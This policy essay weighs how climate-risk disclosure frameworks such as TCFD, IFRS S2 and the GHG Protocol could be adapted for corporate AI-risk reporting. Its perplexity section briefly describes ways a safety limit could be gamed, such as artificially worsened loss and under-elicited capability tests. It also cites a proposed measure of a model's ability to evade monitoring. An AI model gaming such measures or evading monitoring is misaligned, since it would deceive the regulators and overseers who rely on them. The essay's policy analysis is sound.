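> One supplier's model screens 90 per cent of the bank's card payments for fraud and drafts 40 per cent of its small-business credit assessments. The bank considered three events that could happen in the next two years. First, the supplier could withdraw the model at 30 days' notice. A replacement would take six months, so the bank would rely on older software for the five months after the notice period, and fraud losses would rise by about $6 million a month. With $12 million for the replacement, the total would be $42 million, or 3 per cent of annual profit. The fraud estimate is rough because it comes from a two-day outage. Second, an update could make credit assessments unreliable, and staff could take three months to notice. The bank would have to review 9,000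 applications. It expects $10 million in extra loan losses, and it would have refused credit to some sound businesses. Third, a regulator could bar the model from credit decisions. Loan officers would take over, and decisions would take nine days instead of two. The bank could absorb any of these losses, but it could not screen payments if the supplier's cloud provider failed, because the older software runs on the same cloud. It will move that software by June.

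An investor can compare the 90 per cent with the figure at other banks, include the $42 million in a valuation, and check in July whether the software has moved. The sentence about refused businesses also gives outsiders useful information, although an investor test might not require it.

Criminals could use the second answer to learn when the bank's defences would be weakest. Saeri and colleagues argue that a company can acknowledge a weakness without describing its defences in detail. They propose that companies send sensitive details to regulators in confidence, alongside the public report. The bank could publish the cost of losing its supplier and tell only its supervisor about the shared cloud. But they note that in most jurisdictions, large companies other than frontier developers have no confidential channel for reporting AI risks beyond existing rules on matters such as cybersecurity.

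### Matching the questions to the company

A food manufacturer and a frontier developer should not have to answer the same questions. Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers: risks that all large companies report, risks to which a company's sector is vulnerable, and risks for which a company is responsible because of its role in AI. A bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks that use AI under the first tier, AI-assisted fraud under the second, and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, under the third.

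The sector tier follows the industry guidance in IFRS S2, and the role tier follows the three scopes of emissions in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard. The common core's closest climate equivalent is the seven metric categories that IFRS S2 applies to every industry, from emissions to executive pay.

The role tier is the loosest of these analogies. The scopes sort a single quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas, by where it arises, whereas AI roles sort responsibilities, which have no common unit. The bank and its supplier may each consider the other responsible for a faulty credit assessment, so a regulator would have to specify each one's responsibilities. It could require the bank to report how it chose and tested the model, and the supplier to report how it trained the model.

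The sector tier could also grow quickly. Saeri and colleagues would use their expert panel's ratings to decide which sectors are vulnerable, and the length of the questionnaire depends on which rating a regulator chooses as the threshold. Among the 100 largest companies, 813 of the 2,300 combinations of company and risk are rated "extremely vulnerable", or about eight of 23 risks per company. Including "highly vulnerable" would raise the average to about 11. Including "moderately vulnerable" would bring in nearly all 23, and the tier would no longer narrow the list.

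Saeri and colleagues also want companies to tie each mitigation to a named risk. They found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation but rarely said which risk it was for. In climate reporting, the connection is often obvious, as with a flood wall, and IFRS S2 also requires companies to describe how they have responded to the risks they identified. By contrast, "human oversight" of an AI system could be meant to catch biased decisions, fraud or dangerous instructions, and a reviewer who is good at catching one may miss the others.

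ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding it. If the organisation also listed the risk that each control addresses, this would create the link between risks and controls that Saeri and colleagues want.

### Fixed questions or broad principles

A fixed list of questions lets readers compare companies and see which answers are missing. It also encourages companies to tick boxes, and it can miss a risk that appeared after the regulator wrote it. Broad principles let each company describe what matters in its own business, but two companies can follow the same principle and produce reports with nothing in common. The TCFD leaned towards principles, and its scenario guidance warns that it is not a checklist.

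CDP, a non-profit whose climate questionnaire has followed IFRS S2 since 2024, provides some evidence on fixed lists. Its *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) examined 10,413 company responses from 2025 and found that 87 per cent of companies answered at least four-fifths of the relevant questions. These companies had agreed to take part, so others might answer fewer. While 88 per cent answered every governance question and 83 per cent every risk-management question, only 31 per cent answered every question on metrics. This is compatible with the TCFD's finding that metrics were the most common disclosure, because the TCFD looked for any relevant metric and CDP counted complete sets. Most companies readily publish some numbers, but not all the numbers a reader needs for a comparison.

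A high completion rate does not show that a questionnaire is useful, and this matters more for AI than for climate. Governance questions are the easiest to complete and to adapt from climate to AI, so an AI questionnaire made up mostly of them could have a very high completion rate and reveal little.

The Hiroshima reporting framework has already moved from open questions towards fixed ones. Saeri and colleagues report that reviewers of its first round found the answers general, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has structured questions and separate ones for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also includes questions about systemic risks and about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But it still has no question that requires a company to name a risk it faces or link a safeguard to one.

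It makes sense to standardize the questions that have factual answers and leave the explanations open. The rules could require every company to list its important AI systems and suppliers, name the executive who can stop a system, say which of the core risks apply, and match each of those risks to a safeguard. The company would then explain in its own words why those safeguards are enough. A company that answers "does not apply" should have to give a reason, as it must when it excludes a control under ISO/IEC 42001.

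Scenarios need the same treatment, and here AI regulators have reason to depart from IFRS S2. If every bank chooses its own scenarios, nobody can tell which bank is most exposed to the loss of a major AI supplier. A regulator could set one or two scenarios for each sector, such as the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. There is a precedent in finance, where the TCFD left financial institutions out of its 2020 guidance because regulators and international groups were already working on climate scenarios and stress tests for them. But with a common scenario, a whole industry may prepare only for the event the regulator imagined. Each company should therefore have to add at least one scenario of its own, chosen because it would harm that company most.

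## Choosing what to measure

Investors can compare two companies' emissions because both report them in tonnes. AI has no equivalent unit, though developers and researchers have proposed several measures that might become one.

### How companies count emissions

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose main rulebook, the Corporate Standard, was published in 2001 and last fully revised in 2004. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026) lists the principles companies must apply: relevance, completeness, consistency, transparency and accuracy. These do not include comparability between companies, and the standard allows companies to make choices that change their emissions total.

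One such choice is the organisational boundary, which determines whose emissions count as the company's own. Under the equity-share method, a company counts its ownership percentage of each operation's emissions. Under the control methods, it counts all emissions from operations it controls and none from the rest. It can define control as either directing an operation's financial policies (financial control) or running it from day to day (operational control). In an example from the vendor Keslio's carbon accounting glossary, a company's own operations emit 1,000 tonnes. It also runs a site that emits 300 tonnes, but owns 40 per cent of it and does not financially control it. Finally, it owns 25 per cent of a terminal that emits 200 tonnes, but has no control over it. The company's total is 1,170 tonnes by equity share, 1,300 by operational control and 1,000 by financial control.

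The US Environmental Protection Agency describes operational control as the most common method for setting boundaries. In February 2025, a GHG Protocol working group considered allowing only one method, to make disclosures easier to compare (GHG Protocol 2025). Boundaries were still under revision that December, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025).

The company then sorts its emissions into the three scopes. For a bakery chain, gas burned in the ovens is Scope 1, electricity for the shops is Scope 2, and growing the wheat is Scope 3. The sorting also depends on the company's boundary. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* explains that a company using the financial control approach leaves a joint venture it doesn't financially control out of its Scopes 1 and 2, and considers its share of the venture's emissions under Scope 3 as an investment.

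Most companies calculate their emissions instead of measuring gas at the chimney. They multiply the recorded amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity typically releases. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a haulier that burns a million litres reports about 2,700 tonnes.

The last step converts every gas into carbon dioxide equivalent. Suppose a company emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100 tonnes of methane. Over a century, a tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the methane counts as 2,800 tonnes and the company reports 12,800 tonnes. Over 20 years, methane causes about 80 times as much warming, which would make the total 18,000 tonnes. Scientists can estimate both figures, but using a century is a convention that works because nearly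 everyone follows it.

### Where the tonne causes trouble

The same tonne of emissions can appear in several reports. Emissions from a coal-fired power station are Scope 1 for the generator, Scope 2 for a factory that buys the electricity, and Scope 3 for a shop that sells the factory's goods. The protocol's designers intended this overlap because all three businesses can help reduce the emissions, and it does no harm unless somebody adds the reports together. Inconsistent boundaries are a worse problem because they cause double counting within Scope 1. Suppose the company that runs Keslio's 300-tonne site uses operational control, and the owner of the other 60 per cent uses equity share. The first reports 300 tonnes and the second reports 180, for a total of 480.

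Supplier data are often estimates. A carmaker that doesn't know what its steel supplier emits may multiply its spending on steel by the industry's average emissions per dollar. If it then pays 10 per cent more for steel made with half the emissions, its reported emissions from steel go up by 10 per cent.

Companies and investors have fought hardest over Scope 3. Most of the emissions connected with an oil company come from customers burning its fuel, and a report without Scope 3 leaves these out. Companies reply that they cannot control or verify these emissions, and that requests for data burden small suppliers with no reporting duty of their own. The ISSB and the EU kept Scope 3, while the SEC dropped it from its final rule.

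Even a perfect count of a company's emissions would measure its contribution to harm, not the money it stands to lose. A beachfront hotel may emit almost nothing and still be destroyed by a storm. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, two companies that each emit a million tonnes both owe $50 million, but one may be able to pass the cost on to customers while the other goes bankrupt. IFRS S2 therefore also requires companies to report how much of their assets or business is vulnerable to climate risk.

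### Candidates for an AI unit

A measure of AI risk should rise when the risk rises, and the same figure should represent the same level of risk at different companies. A company should not be able to improve its figure without reducing the risk.

| Measure | Valid? | Comparable? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | For contribution to warming, not for exposure | Mostly, if boundaries match | Partly |
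| Training compute | Weakly, and less each year | In principle | Partly |
| Incident counts | Only with a measure of severity | No | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes, for the danger tested | Only with identical tests | Partly |
| Safety spending | No | Only with an official list of what counts | No |
| Perplexity | Partly | Only on shared text, in shared units | Only with inspection |

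Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is AI's closest equivalent to tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. Developers can calculate it from their hardware records, though they usually keep the result secret. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warned that relying on this threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*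 (2026). A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming from one year to the next, but a regulator would have to keep lowering a compute threshold because the same amount of compute produces increasingly capable models.

Dangerous-capability evaluations come closer to the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate steps towards a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The test measures how much the model's help raises the success rate. Suppose one developer's model raises it from 10 to 25 per cent, and another's, on a harder task, raises it from 1 to 4 per cent. The first model adds more percentage points, but the second quadruples the success rate, while the first multiplies it by two and a half. Nobody can rank the two models unless both developers run the same test on similar people.

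A developer can also get a reassuring result by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. And tests become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI tracked scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting the scores.

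Safety spending fits easily into annual accounts because it is measured in money, but it shows effort rather than safety. A company may spend more because its models are more dangerous. It can also relabel ordinary work as safety work, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, when they tried to define which uses of compute improve AI capabilities. They counted doubtful cases as capabilities work so that companies would gain less from relabelling.

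The EU's taxonomy of green activities uses a similar default, counting revenue as green only if the company shows that it comes from an activity on an official list. Nipper, Ostermaier and Theis (2022), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Standardized Sustainability Metrics*, asked online participants to act as private investors and judge 18 versions of a company. When green revenue and a sustainability rating pointed in different directions, green revenue had more influence on whether they would invest. Investors with real money at stake may behave differently. But if they trust official figures this readily, a badly chosen figure for AI would mislead them more than a vague description would.

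### Why incidents do not add up

Suppose Company A reports ten incidents in which its chatbot revealed one customer's address to another. Company B reports one incident, in which it blocked a criminal's attempt to use its model to attack a hospital's network. A simple count makes A look ten times worse than B.

A regulator could give the attack a weight, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol does for methane. With a weight of 5, A scores 10 and B scores 5, so A is still worse. With a weight of 50, B is five times worse than A. Scientists can derive methane's weight by measuring how much heat it traps compared with carbon dioxide, but a revealed address and a failed attack share no effect that could be compared in this way.

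Converting both incidents to money makes the comparison depend on a guess about B. If each revealed address costs $20,000, A's total is $200,000. B did no damage, so its cost depends on what might have happened. A 1 per cent chance of $100 million in damage comes to $1 million, five times A's total, while a 0.1 per cent chance comes to $100,000, or half of A's total. No record exists that would show which guess is better.

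Incident counts also penalise companies for monitoring their AI. A company that starts monitoring its chatbot properly will find more incidents than before, while a competitor that doesn't monitor can truthfully report none. Readers also need to know how much each company uses AI, because 50 errors in 1,000 decisions are far worse than 50 in 10 million.

### Perplexity

The newest candidate comes from OpenAI. Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, its developer trains it to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

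In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The idea has earlier support in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022), which found that perplexity predicted models' behaviour better than their size or training compute did.

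Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A consistent series from a single developer can therefore reveal an important change, although *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

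Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

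Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and so would look closer to any fixed limit. Developers could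 fix this by reporting loss per character on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Under a limit, a developer benefits if its model looks worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, though it could do almost everything else. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan likewise argues that a developer could worsen its figure with almost no downside, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026)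 summarises both points. Kaplan would add three measures, which have no common unit: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

For most companies, reporting technical metrics such as perplexity wouldn't help investors much. If a bank disclosed the perplexity of its supplier's model, investors still wouldn't know whether the bank lets the model approve loans.

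### Applying the scopes to AI

The idea behind the scopes still helps sort what a company has to describe. A medical software company might train its own model to read scans, buy a general-purpose model to draft letters, and sell both functions to hospitals. For its own model, it would report how it trained and tested the system. For the purchased model, it would name the supplier and version and explain what it uses the model for. For customers' use, it would describe what hospitals do with the software, what failures they have reported, and which uses the company forbids.

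If the company trains the bought-in model further on its own patient letters, it could call the result its own or its supplier's, so the boundary needs a rule here too. A sensible rule would follow operational control. The company would treat a model as its own once it has changed the model's behaviour through training, and would still name the supplier of the original. One failure could appear in both the supplier's report and the hospital's, so serious incidents should carry a shared reference number that lets readers match the two accounts.

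Emission factors have no equivalent in AI. Making a tonne of steel produces the same emissions whoever buys it, but a model's risk depends on how the buyer uses it. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a vision model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to process returned stock. The hospital could harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer could lose money to fraudsters who fool it. Both control how they deploy the model but not how the developer trained it.

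A single accuracy figure from the developer would not be enough for the hospital. Suppose 90 per cent of the test images showed lighter skin, on which the model was right 96 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent showed darker skin, on which it was right 76 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 94 per cent. At a hospital where half the patients have darker skin, accuracy would fall to 86 per cent. To report on its risk, a deployer therefore needs its supplier to provide:

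- test results for its own kind of use, broken down by the groups it serves
- known weaknesses, and serious incidents at other customers
- the exact model version, with notice before it changes
- which safeguards the supplier operates and which it leaves to the customer
- the other companies on which the service depends, such as a cloud provider

A small hospital has little power to make a large AI developer answer questions about risk. A carmaker that can't get emissions data from its steel supplier can use an industry average, but a hospital has no such average. A disclosure rule could require the developer to provide the information, or at least require the hospital to state what it asked for and did not receive.

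### Reporting without a common unit

Without an agreed unit, AI reports will resemble the TCFD's narrative items on governance and strategy more than its emissions tables. Companies can still publish numbers, but each must be in its own unit. A bank could report how many people a privacy failure affected, how much money it lost to AI-assisted fraud, and what share of loan decisions it reversed on appeal. It should not combine these into a single score, because the choice of weights would determine the result.

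Figures that can't be compared between companies can still show a trend within one company, as OpenAI's perplexity series did. This only works if the method stays the same. When a developer replaces a test that has become too easy, it should run the old and new tests on the same model for at least one reporting period. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or the test.

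## Getting companies to report

A voluntary template is useful only if companies fill it in, and the TCFD could not require them to. Yet by 2023 governments in many countries had begun writing its recommendations into law. Anyone hoping to repeat this for AI needs to know why companies began to report and why governments followed.

### How the TCFD gathered support

In 2012 the Financial Stability Board, whose members include finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, set up a task force of banks, auditors and investors to recommend what banks should disclose about their risks. For its climate task force it again chose people who write or use company reports, this time from many industries across the G20 countries. The climate task force consulted more than 2,700 people in 43 countries.

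This gave the recommendations a following before anyone had used them. When the final version came out in June 2017, more than 100 chief executives publicly backed it. The next month, 390 investors called on G20 leaders to support it. Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, pressed the largest corporate emitters to report in line with the recommendations. Business groups helped companies apply them. For example, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development brought four large oil and gas companies together in October 2017 to show how they were applying the recommendations, and later did the same for electricity, chemicals, cars and other industries.

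Official pressure came later. In July 2021 the Financial Stability Board encouraged financial authorities to base their disclosure frameworks for companies in every sector on the TCFD's recommendations. Nineteen jurisdictions had adopted or proposed matching requirements by 2023, and together they produced close to 60 per cent of the world's output.

The TCFD credits the spread of its recommendations to the companies that volunteered to report, the investors who asked for reports, and the Board's work with governments. It also thinks a voluntary start helped, because companies could develop their reporting gradually. Since all three kinds of support grew at the same time, nobody can tell how much each mattered.

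### Signing up and reporting

The number of TCFD supporters rose from just over 100 in 2017 to about 500 in 2018, 1,500 in 2020 and 4,850 in 2023. These figures overstate the amount of reporting, because supporters only had to declare that they backed the recommendations, not follow them. The list also included governments and civil society groups.

The TCFD's review of 1,365 large companies is the better measure. For the 2022 financial year, 58 per cent disclosed at least five of the 11 recommended items, up from 18 per cent for 2020, but only 4 per cent disclosed all 11. The average number of items disclosed rose from 3.2 to 5.3 over the same period. The review covered only companies with reports in English.

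Some of this growth came from requirements that several governments were already introducing. European companies disclosed 7.2 items on average and North American ones 4.6. Legal requirements may have contributed to this gap, although European investors may also have asked for more. Larger companies also disclosed more, with those worth at least $12.3 billion averaging 6.7 items and those worth less than $3.2 billion averaging 3.9. Technology and media companies had the lowest average of any industry, at 3.7, and they averaged 1.7 in a wider sample of about 3,100 companies of all sizes.

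The TCFD wanted companies to put this information in their main financial filings, where errors have legal consequences, but most did not. For 2022, the information was four times as likely to appear in sustainability and annual reports as in financial filings, down from eight times in 2020.

There is also evidence that some companies wanted credit for supporting the TCFD without being open about their risks. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Bingler and colleagues, who used a machine-learning model to analyse supporters' reports. Bingler and colleagues judged the support to be mostly "cheap talk", because the companies chose to report mainly information that was not material. Much of what companies disclosed after 2017 may have been old information in a new format.

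An AI scheme that counted signatories would have the same problem. It should count reports, and preferably the number of questions each report answers.

### From the TCFD to national rules

The handover to the ISSB gave the template a permanent owner. In July 2023 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate more than 95 per cent of the world's financial markets, endorsed the ISSB standards and asked its 130 member jurisdictions to consider using them. This put the template before the regulators who could make it compulsory. Companies have also kept using the old format since the task force disbanded. Dewey found it in nearly all of the voluntary climate reports filed in California by spring 2026, although companies could have chosen another.

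Counts of countries using the ISSB standards should be read as carefully as counts of supporters. According to ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards*, the official count rose from just over 20 in May 2024 to 30 that November and 36 in June 2025. But the IFRS Foundation (2025) included jurisdictions that were still finalising their plans in the 36. It published detailed profiles of 17 jurisdictions and shorter snapshots of 16 others. The table combines a breakdown of the profiles from XBRL International (2025), a non-profit that develops digital reporting standards, with a breakdown of the snapshots from RegTech Analyst's *ISSB standards gain traction in global markets*.

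| Position in June 2025 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Approach settled, aiming for full adoption | 14 |
| Approach settled, climate standard only | 2 |
| Approach settled, parts of the standards | 1 |
| Approach not final, matching standards already published | 12 |
| Approach not final, standards proposed | 3 |
| Approach not final, still considering | 1 |
| No profile or snapshot | 3 |

S&P Global's more recent count of 35 adopters leaves out jurisdictions that only plan to adopt the standards. But it does not separate full from partial adoption, and it includes countries where companies may ignore the standards.

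Countries can also drop a mandate after adopting it. Brazil was one of the 17 jurisdictions with a settled approach in June 2025, but a year later it replaced its mandate with "comply or explain". South Korea, by contrast, expanded its mandate in July 2026. It lowered the asset threshold at which listed companies must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion, because conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and the government wanted companies to manage their energy risks.

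Canada's standards board wrote national versions of IFRS S1 and S2, but companies do not have to use them. Securities regulators had planned a mandate but paused the work on 23 April 2025, citing competitiveness. Investor groups have since asked them to resume it. Sood (2026), in *Will mandatory sustainability disclosures strengthen Canada's capital markets?*, adds that a June 2024 law against misleading environmental claims had already weakened voluntary reporting. Some companies withdrew their sustainability reports and others cut the detail.

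AI rules could repeat the problem with the Canadian law. If a government punishes false statements about AI safety but does not require companies to make any statements, a company's safest course is to publish less.

### New Zealand's mandate

New Zealand was the first country to require comprehensive climate reports under binding standards. Parliament passed the law in 2021, and it applied to financial years beginning in 2023 or later. It covered about 170 organisations: listed companies worth more than NZ$60 million, and banks, insurers and fund managers with more than NZ$1 billion in assets. The External Reporting Board (XRB), which sets the country's accounting standards, wrote the climate standards, following the TCFD's model.

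The XRB also paid for a study of the results, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework*, by Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 70 people in 2023, before the first mandatory reports, and 48 in 2025, and interviewed 20 in the first round and 18 in the second. They also used a language model to read more than 700 reports for the financial years 2015 to 2024, and scored each report for breadth (how many of the requirements it addressed) and depth (how much information it gave).

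Reports improved in both respects and in every part of the template. Risk management was the thinnest part in 2021 and became one of the fullest. Metrics and targets lagged, much as metrics did in answers to CDP's questionnaire.

The earlier paper by Gehricke and colleagues gives the best evidence that the law caused the improvement. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a rule takes effect and checks whether later results depart from it. Reporting had been improving slowly, but both the number of reports and their compliance with the standards jumped when the mandate began. Some of the jump might have happened anyway, since the method has no comparison group and the ISSB published its standards in the same year, but the jump is hard to explain without the law.

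In the same paper, companies that had reported early explained why. Most had started around the time Parliament passed the law, two years before they had to. Their most common reasons were gaining a better reputation and working climate risk into their strategy, followed by preparing for the mandate. Much of the "voluntary" reporting in New Zealand was therefore practice for a requirement that companies knew was coming.

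The first mandatory reports had gaps that the rules allowed. Companies made heavy use of temporary exemptions, especially from estimating the financial effects of climate change and from giving earlier years' figures for comparison.

In the 2025 survey, most respondents put their internal and external costs below NZ$250,000 each. Very few gave a figure above NZ$500,000, and most of those had not reported before the mandate. The burden is heavier for smaller companies. A total of NZ$500,000 would be 0.05 per cent of the value of a company worth NZ$1 billion, but 0.8 per cent for one worth NZ$60 million.

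Respondents worried less than before about having to follow several frameworks at once. Organisations still struggled with unreliable data and scenario analysis, and many still relied on consultants. Some, especially investors, saw little demand for their reports. Investors and lenders said in interviews that companies had become easier to compare, but did not say this had clearly changed their decisions. These answers come from small groups of volunteers, and people with an interest in climate reporting were probably more likely to volunteer.

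The mandate also affected companies it didn't cover, because most respondents asked their suppliers and customers for climate information, usually emissions and targets. An AI mandate could spread the same way if banks and hospitals had to ask their suppliers about the models they use.

In October 2025, nine months before the evaluation came out, the government announced that it would raise the reporting threshold for listed companies to NZ$1 billion and exempt fund managers, citing the cost of compliance. These changes would free about half of the reporting organisations from the duty to report. They would spare smaller companies, for which the cost is the heaviest burden, but they would also exempt the fund managers who decide where much of the country's savings go.

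The remaining companies will probably move to the international standard. In June 2026 the XRB proposed a version of IFRS S2 that would become mandatory only in 2033. It noted that investors treat Australia and New Zealand as a single market, and Australia's standard already follows IFRS S2. New Zealand's reports improved within two years of the start of its mandate, and in about the same time politicians decided to require fewer of them.

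### Shareholder proposals

Where no law requires a report, investors can ask for one. In the United States they often use Rule 14a-8, an SEC rule from the 1940s. Ballotpedia explains that the rule lets shareholders who own enough shares require a company to put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The company prints the proposal in the voting papers it sends to every shareholder, so a small investor can reach all the others at almost no cost. The proposal might ask the board to publish a report on climate risk. The board may agree to publish one to avoid losing a vote, even a non-binding one, or arguing with its largest owners.

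Research suggests that this kind of pressure works. The 2025 paper by Gehricke and colleagues reviews earlier studies, including one by Reid and Toffel in 2009, which found that investor pressure increased voluntary reporting. Another, by Flammer and colleagues in 2021, found that investors who asked companies about climate risk got better disclosure, especially when the investors were institutions such as pension funds. However, investors may choose to approach the companies most likely to agree.

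On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule. In a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule, and that a federal rule has kept the states from developing their own. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders could put a proposal to a vote.

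A second change would affect proposals that shareholders bring to a meeting without having them included in the company's proxy materials. Managers could vote on these proposals with the shares of any investor who had returned a voting form, unless the investor ticked a box to forbid it. McRitchie (2026), a shareholder advocate who opposes the plan, objects in *Lobby Day* that silence would count as consent. McRitchie also reports the SEC's estimate that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. The SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, so its estimate cannot show whether companies and their owners would be better off.

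The proposal was still pending at the start of December. Public comments closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the annual meetings of spring 2027. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, has asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think a lawsuit could challenge and pause the change, and that some investors fear states would compete to offer companies the weakest rules.

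Rule 14a-8 has already lost part of its enforcement. For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal could ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, by Keel, May and Pustulka, reports that they ended the practice on 14 August 2026. A company that drops a proposal now does so at its own legal risk, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue. Large pension funds can afford to sue more easily than the small investors who depend on the rule.

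Shareholders can use the same rule to ask for reports on AI. If the SEC abolishes it, shareholders seeking AI reports will lack a tool that was available when climate reporting was voluntary. The rule has never applied to unlisted companies.

### The Hiroshima framework so far

The Hiroshima reporting framework grew out of talks on AI among the G7 countries in 2023. The OECD launched it in February 2025, and 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round.

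The Hiroshima framework's 24 participants can't be compared directly with the TCFD's thousands of supporters. Organisations take part in the framework by answering its questions, so all 24 did some reporting. Far fewer organisations also build advanced AI than emit greenhouse gases. Twenty-four reports could be a reasonable start for frontier developers, but they are very few for the thousands of companies that only use AI.

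The first-round answers were hard to compare, as climate reports had been before the TCFD. The OECD responded with version 2.0 in May 2026, 15 months after the launch. The TCFD took four years to replace its original guidance on how to apply its recommendations, and it never changed the 11 items. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology but makes it harder to follow an organisation from one round to the next. The OECD could avoid much of this problem by keeping a fixed core of questions and revising the rest.

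### Which of these forces exist for AI

AI reporting has official sponsors, but they have less power over companies than the TCFD's sponsor, the Financial Stability Board, had. The Board's members could write its recommendations into the rules for banks and listed companies. The OECD can recommend and persuade, and nobody with the Board's standing has asked securities regulators to adopt the Hiroshima questions. Regulators have shown some interest. Saeri and colleagues note that in 2025 a committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors called American companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", though the committee cannot make rules.

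The largest gap is in coordinated demand from investors, who want to know about AI risk but have not united behind a single template as they did for climate risk in 2017. Without that pressure, companies have little reason to respond to requests for information. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 of the companies in their study, inviting them to correct errors or add missing documents, and only 16 replied. Companies can easily ignore researchers, but would probably be more responsive to their ten largest shareholders. Some companies do see a use for the information. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, helped fund the study.

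Companies also had a selfish reason to back the TCFD, because they could expect one common questionnaire to replace several. Most companies do not yet receive competing questionnaires about AI, so a common template would add to their work. This could change if customers, insurers and regulators each start sending their own questionnaires.

An industry-led group would be the easiest part of the TCFD's method to copy, since AI developers already cooperate through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Companies are more likely to answer questions that their peers helped write, but those peers may write easier questions. The TCFD reduced this risk by including investors and lenders, who wanted the answers. An AI group would need them too, along with people who could represent those outside the company.

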